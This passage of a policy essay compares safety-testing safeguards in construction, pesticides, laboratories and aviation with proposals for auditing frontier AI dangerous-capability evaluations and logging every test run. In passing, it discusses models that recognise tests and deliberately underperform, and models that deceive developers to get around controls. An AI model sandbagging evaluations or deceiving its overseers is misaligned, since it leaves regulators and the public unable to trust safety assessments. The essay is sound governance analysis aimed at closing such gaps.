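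### Handing over the full testing history

Recommendation 113.23 of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry addresses selective presentation most directly. It would require every certificate to include copies of the supporting test results. Manufacturers would have to give the construction regulator the product's full testing history and supply, on request, every test result that supports a claim about fire performance.

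The Inquiry's proposal would make it illegal for a manufacturer to withhold a failed test, even if nobody asked for it. The British government accepted this in principle, but the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) proposes a narrower rule. The regulator could obtain any information it considers necessary to satisfy itself that a product is lawful, but it would have to ask. Asking has failed before, when the British Board of Agrément wrote to Arconic at least twelve times without learning about the cassette test.

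The white paper would close part of this gap by requiring manufacturers to tell certification bodies about past tests that may be relevant, including failures, and to pass on later results. That requirement would have covered the cassette test, although the words "may be relevant" could let a manufacturer exclude a bad result as an anomaly. Certification bodies would have to take reasonable steps to keep their certificates up to date. The regulator could also collect each body's pass and failure rates, which might point to a lenient laboratory. Manufacturers would owe designers and builders less. They would have to take "all reasonable steps" to meet legitimate requests, which could mean showing someone a paper copy in person.

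The government dropped an earlier idea that manufacturers should declare in advance whether a test was for research or for bringing a product to market. The declaration would have protected development testing, but a manufacturer could have labelled every doubtful test as research.

None of these duties is in force. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists the recommendation as in progress. It will count as complete when manufacturers can back their claims with evidence and the regulator has enough power to demand information. The government could therefore mark it complete without anyone handing over a full testing history. The government has since published its response to the consultation, but the new duties still need legislation.

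AI developers could comply with the Inquiry's version more easily than insulation makers, because their software can list every run, but the list would be hard to interpret. Suppose a dangerous-capability test has 100 questions, 60 correct answers is the danger level, and a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly. A single run will reach 60 about 3 percent of the time, so if the developer discloses 200 runs, about six will reach the danger level by chance. The European fire test has a rule for combining results from different specimens, but AI developers have no agreed rule or pass mark. A sensible rule would average the repeats of each setup and then take the highest average. The developer would have to set both the rule and the pass mark before testing.

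California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code* section 22757.12) requires developers to disclose only summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers must keep what they redact from a published document for five years, but this section doesn't require them to keep evaluation runs that were never in the document.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which does not require such records. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027.

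### Announcing a study before it starts

Under EU food law (Regulation (EU) 2019/1381), before the result of a study is known, a company must notify the European Food Safety Authority of any study it commissions to support an application, including a pesticide application. The notice gives the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned end dates. The laboratory must also notify the authority, which can then compare both sets of notices with the studies it receives.

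The penalty is delay. An application that relies on an unannounced study is invalid unless the company has a good reason for not announcing it. The company can announce the study and reapply, but the authorities then wait six months before they start checking the new application. A company that announced a study but left it out of its application faces a similar wait. If the authority notices the gap only during its assessment, it pauses the assessment until six months after the company submits the missing data.

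The notice rule works because the company needs permission to sell and because an animal study takes months. Neither condition holds for most AI tests, so a developer could run a quick private test before giving notice, just as it could before pre-registering. An in-house test also has no outside laboratory to file the second notice. The rule would carry over best if an outsider kept the test questions from the developer until it had filed its notice. Each notice would have to cover a whole series of runs, since a regulator would learn very little from several thousand separate notices.

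The penalty could be useful even without a licensing system. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework under which CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the developer would gain by answering questions slowly. If the deadline paused until every announced result had arrived, as it does in Europe, slow answers would delay the release instead.

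### Keeping records that an inspector can follow

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for planning, recording and storing safety studies. The FDA issued its version in 1978 after a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an Illinois company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for many manufacturers. Investigators found that staff had invented results and replaced dead animals without recording it. A jury convicted three of the company's former officials in 1983.

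Under the American rules, a study follows a written protocol, and one scientist, the study director, is responsible for all of it. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and give a reason. A quality assurance unit, whose members don't work on the study, inspects it. The unit also keeps a master schedule, which lists every such study at the laboratory by test substance, with its sponsor, start date and current status. An inspector can use the schedule to find a study that somebody started and never reported. But each schedule covers one laboratory, so if a sponsor tries three laboratories, no single schedule shows all three studies.

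Record-keeping rules carry over well to AI evaluation. A developer can log runs automatically and send an outside body a daily hash of the log, a short code that would change if anyone altered the log, so nobody could rewrite old entries undetected. The European code of practice already asks signatories to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help show whether the model was really trying and whether its tools worked, but they reveal nothing about evaluations the developer left out.

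Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) requires a laboratory to record faithfully what it did, even if the study was badly designed. That was the right remedy for laboratory fraud, but an AI developer that used weak prompts could comply fully and still report scores that greatly understate the model's capabilities.

### Watching the test and identifying the specimen

Witnesses at the Thermo-Lag tests checked the furnace but did not build the specimens. American aircraft rules guard against this problem by requiring the applicant to show that an aircraft or part conforms to its design before presenting it for an official test. The applicant normally may not change it between showing this and presenting it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that governments should model AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, so this rule is a natural one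 to borrow.

Identifying what was tested is easier in AI than in construction. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in a file, and a hash (a short code computed from that file) shows whether the tested version is the one on sale, while a hand-glued panel has no such code. But customers also get the instructions, filters, tools and reasoning settings around the model, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 percent as those changed. The test record therefore has to identify the whole setup.

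Frequent updates are also a problem, because even a trivial change to a model produces a new hash. Repeating every test after each update would be wasteful, so developers need a rule for when results carry over to similar versions. European fire standards contain such rules, and manufacturers helped write them but cannot set them alone. In California, by contrast, each large developer decides in its own framework when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

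Witnessing an AI test is of little use because the witness sees only text appearing on a screen. An evaluator learns more by running a private set of questions on the identified model. The questions usually pass through the developer's computers, so the evaluator needs a contract or a secure system to keep them out of later training, and also needs to replace them from time to time. Neither measure helps if the model recognises that it is being tested. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists this problem among Amodei's reasons for wanting better testing.

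### Reporting bad results that arrive later

American pesticide law requires a company to tell the EPA if, at any time after registration, it has further factual information about unreasonable adverse effects. The British white paper includes a duty to pass on later tests, which follows the same principle.

The duty matters even more for AI because a released model can become more dangerous when users find a better prompt or connect it to better tools, whereas a better test doesn't make a fire door burn faster. A low score at release may therefore be out of date within months.

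California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. According to Mayer Brown (2025), these include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. But deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. A developer that discovers the problem by testing for it may therefore have no incident to report. Large developers also send the office a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

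The EU's AI Act has a similar limit, because its reporting duty depends on what counts as a serious incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems in May 2026, and suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. The European code of practice is closer to pesticide law. Signatories must update their model report if they have reason to think something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. A new test result could meet that condition even if no one has been harmed, although the developer decides whether it does.

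### Choosing the evaluator

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry wanted the construction regulator to issue certificates itself. The government refused because this would create a new conflict of interest inside the regulator. Under the white paper, certification bodies would instead have to hold a licence, act in the public interest, and declare and manage conflicts of interest. The regulator would take over certification only where it had specific safety concerns. Manufacturers could still choose among the private bodies, including EU-recognised ones that need no British licence. These proposals would make little change to who chooses and pays the certifier, which is what the Gujarat trial changed for auditors.

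Anthropic (2026) goes further in its proposals for AI legislation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that the evaluator should publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Assignment is the important part because a developer that picks its own evaluator can look for a lenient one even if it owns no shares in any of them.

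The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could run the assessments itself because there are only about five frontier laboratories, and that it could do so faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. The British objection is weaker here because CAISI would test models without granting permission to release them. The bigger worry is that CAISI may not have enough staff to finish on time.

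Existing and proposed rules mostly leave the choice of evaluator to developers. The European code calls for independent external evaluators, but exempts a signatory if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 concern the auditors. Under SB 813, the state would approve private organisations to certify developers, and the original version offered certified developers a defence in lawsuits. If developers could choose among several such organisations, the defence would give them a strong reason to pick a lenient one. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment would make bad auditors easier to trace, but wouldn't stop developers from hiring them.

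Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside the laboratories. He committed Anthropic to this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and in November he included it among his principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him explaining that, however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". NDTV Profit reports that the evaluators would have ongoing, employee-like access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments. They could investigate incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and publish independently within confidentiality and security limits.

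Nuclear regulation offers a close precedent for placing evaluators inside AI developers. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and moves them every few years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An evaluator on site can hear about an undocumented test that was abandoned, which makes this the most promising safeguard against unlogged runs. But a resident inspector works for the government, whereas an AI evaluator who is there at the developer's invitation has to consider that the developer could ask them to leave. The safeguard carries over in full only if the law guarantees evaluators access.

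### Penalties for misleading statements

A developer can keep perfect records and still write a misleading summary. SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements is meant to prevent this, but legislators softened it before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for developers subject to the law's fuller duties, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that gives an incomplete answer to a formal request for information can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

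A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the rule gives companies a reason to say nothing about catastrophic risk. The objection is partly right. Large developers have to publish summaries, so they can't say nothing. But the law doesn't define a complete summary, and a lawyer may think it safer to leave out a doubtful test than to describe it.

The wording of a British bill on unsafe cladding covers selective presentation better. According to HCR Law's *The New Building Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would make manufacturers liable for repair costs over "misleading conduct" instead of a "misleading statement", and let courts order them to disclose product information. A manufacturer that shows a customer a passed test and withholds a failed one may have made no false statement, but a court could find its conduct misleading. A committee of MPs was due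 to report on the bill by 8 December 2026, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Remediation Bill* (2026). AI law could copy the bill's wording but not its reliance on compensation, because compensation would come too late after a catastrophe.

### A log of every run

A log of every run of a named dangerous-capability test on a release candidate, the version a developer plans to launch, can combine several of these safeguards. In a hypothetical example, the test has 100 questions about laboratory work and a safety threshold of 60. The developer's system card reports that the model scored 47.

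| Run | Setup | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic prompt | 51 |
| 2 | Basic prompt, web search | 57 |
| 3 | Expert-written prompt, web search | Stopped after 40 questions, 26 correct |
| 4 | Expert-written prompt, web search, safeguards on | 22 |
| 5 | Basic prompt, repeated | 47 |

Every figure in the card is true, but the log shows that 47 percent was the lower of two scores from the weakest setup. Web search added several points. The only run that combined the strongest setup with no safeguards ended early, after the model had answered 26 of 40 questions (65 percent) correctly. If its true rate were 47 percent, it would do at least that well only about 2 percent of the time, provided the first 40 questions were no easier than the rest.

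The log doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Run 3 may have stopped because the search tool crashed, and 40 questions leave a margin of error of about 15 points. The model would have needed to get 34 of the remaining 60 right to reach the threshold. But a reviewer who saw this log would know to ask for a completed run with the third setup. For this purpose, each entry needs the hash of the model, the version of the questions, the settings, the number of tries, the reason for any early stop, and a link to the transcripts.

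#### How a developer could evade it

A developer could most easily get around the log by rehearsing. It could try all four setups on the previous week's checkpoint, find the one with the lowest score, and only then name a release candidate. The log would then contain a single, accurate entry. Starting the log earlier, for instance at the end of the main phase of training, would make this harder. A developer could also rehearse on similar questions under another name, so the duty to log should cover all tests of the same ability, whatever they are called.

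Running the test outside the logging system is harder to prevent. Financial auditors look for missing entries by starting from an independent record, such as a bank statement, and checking that each payment appears in the accounts. The nearest equivalent in AI is the record of computing use, but a run of 100 questions takes so little computing that it would not stand out among a large developer's other work. An auditor would then have to learn of the run from someone who knew about it.

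A legal duty to keep the log would help an employee who knows of a missing run. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the act protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. An employee who knows of only one missing run may be unable to show such a danger, but wouldn't need to if leaving out the run violated the act.

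A developer might also hide the bad run among 2,000 others, but this would achieve little because a reviewer can sort the log by score. False descriptions in the log are a greater risk. If 20 of the 2,000 entries misdescribed the setup, a reviewer who compared 50 random entries with their transcripts would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. To reach 95 percent, the reviewer would have to check about 280.

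A log of test runs can't show that a test was weak from the start, or that the model recognised the test each time and deliberately underperformed. To check for these problems, an outside team would have to try harder than the developer did to get a high score from the model, then compare its best score with the best in the log. This may still fail if the model recognises tests, so evaluators also need other evidence, such as monitoring of the model in ordinary use.

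### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

The objection about cost is stronger in construction than in AI. The white paper estimates that 94 percent of British construction product manufacturers have fewer than 50 employees, and many would struggle to compile decades of test reports. Frontier AI developers are few and large, and their software can write the log as it runs. The main expense would be skilled reviewers, whom a regulator would have to hire from the same companies. Incomplete records also cause problems. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026) reports that British consultants and contractors struggle to trust manufacturers' performance data, which makes it harder for them to specify materials.

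Secrecy is a more serious problem. Respondents to the British consultation feared that competitors would copy their designs, and in response the white paper allows non-disclosure agreements or inspection in person. Publishing an AI log could also help an attacker, because it would show which prompts elicited the most capability from a model in a biological-weapons test. The developer could publish the number of runs, the highest score and the hash of the log, and show the prompts only to reviewers with confidential access, as METR has had. The public would have to trust those reviewers, but investigators could later use the published hash to check that nobody had changed the log.

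Some critics will expect the run log to become a bureaucratic exercise, in which a regulator confirms that it exists but never opens it. British experience supports their concern. The UK Accreditation Service already oversaw certification bodies before the Grenfell fire, but the white paper says that accreditation mainly checks whether a body is competent and follows proper processes, not whether the products are safe. The best protection is to require the reviewer to repeat the most worrying run, since nobody can do that without reading the log.

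The hardest objection to sending every alarming result to a reviewer is that developers might look for danger less eagerly. Morrell and Day had a similar concern about publishing failures from development. A required list of tests would help, because reviewers could see when a developer had skipped one, but it would not make anyone search creatively for new dangers. Starting the log earlier keeps developers from rehearsing tests off the record, but it also exposes more exploratory research. Letting only reviewers see the early entries is probably the best compromise, because it protects researchers from bad publicity, although reviewers could still ask them awkward questions.

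### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it relies on | AI counterpart | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full testing history | Someone able to interpret every result | Log of all runs, with a threshold fixed beforehand | Yes, for reviewers |
| Advance notice of studies | Slow tests and a release that regulators can delay | Announced series of tests with questions held outside | Partly |
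| Laboratory records and inspection | Inspectors with a right of entry | Automatic logs with outside hashes | Yes, but not against weak tests |
| Witnessed tests | A witness who understands what is happening | Outsiders run their own questions | Only in this changed form |
| Identified specimen | A product that stays the same | Hash of the model and record of its setup | Yes, with a rule for updates |
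| Reports of later bad results | A clear trigger for reporting | Duty to report new test results as well as incidents | Yes, and more important than in engineering |
| Independent choice of auditor | Enough qualified auditors | Assigned, government or resident evaluators | Partly, with so few evaluators |
| Penalties for misleading conduct | Evidence of what the company knew | Large fines that also cover omissions | Yes, if the logs survive |
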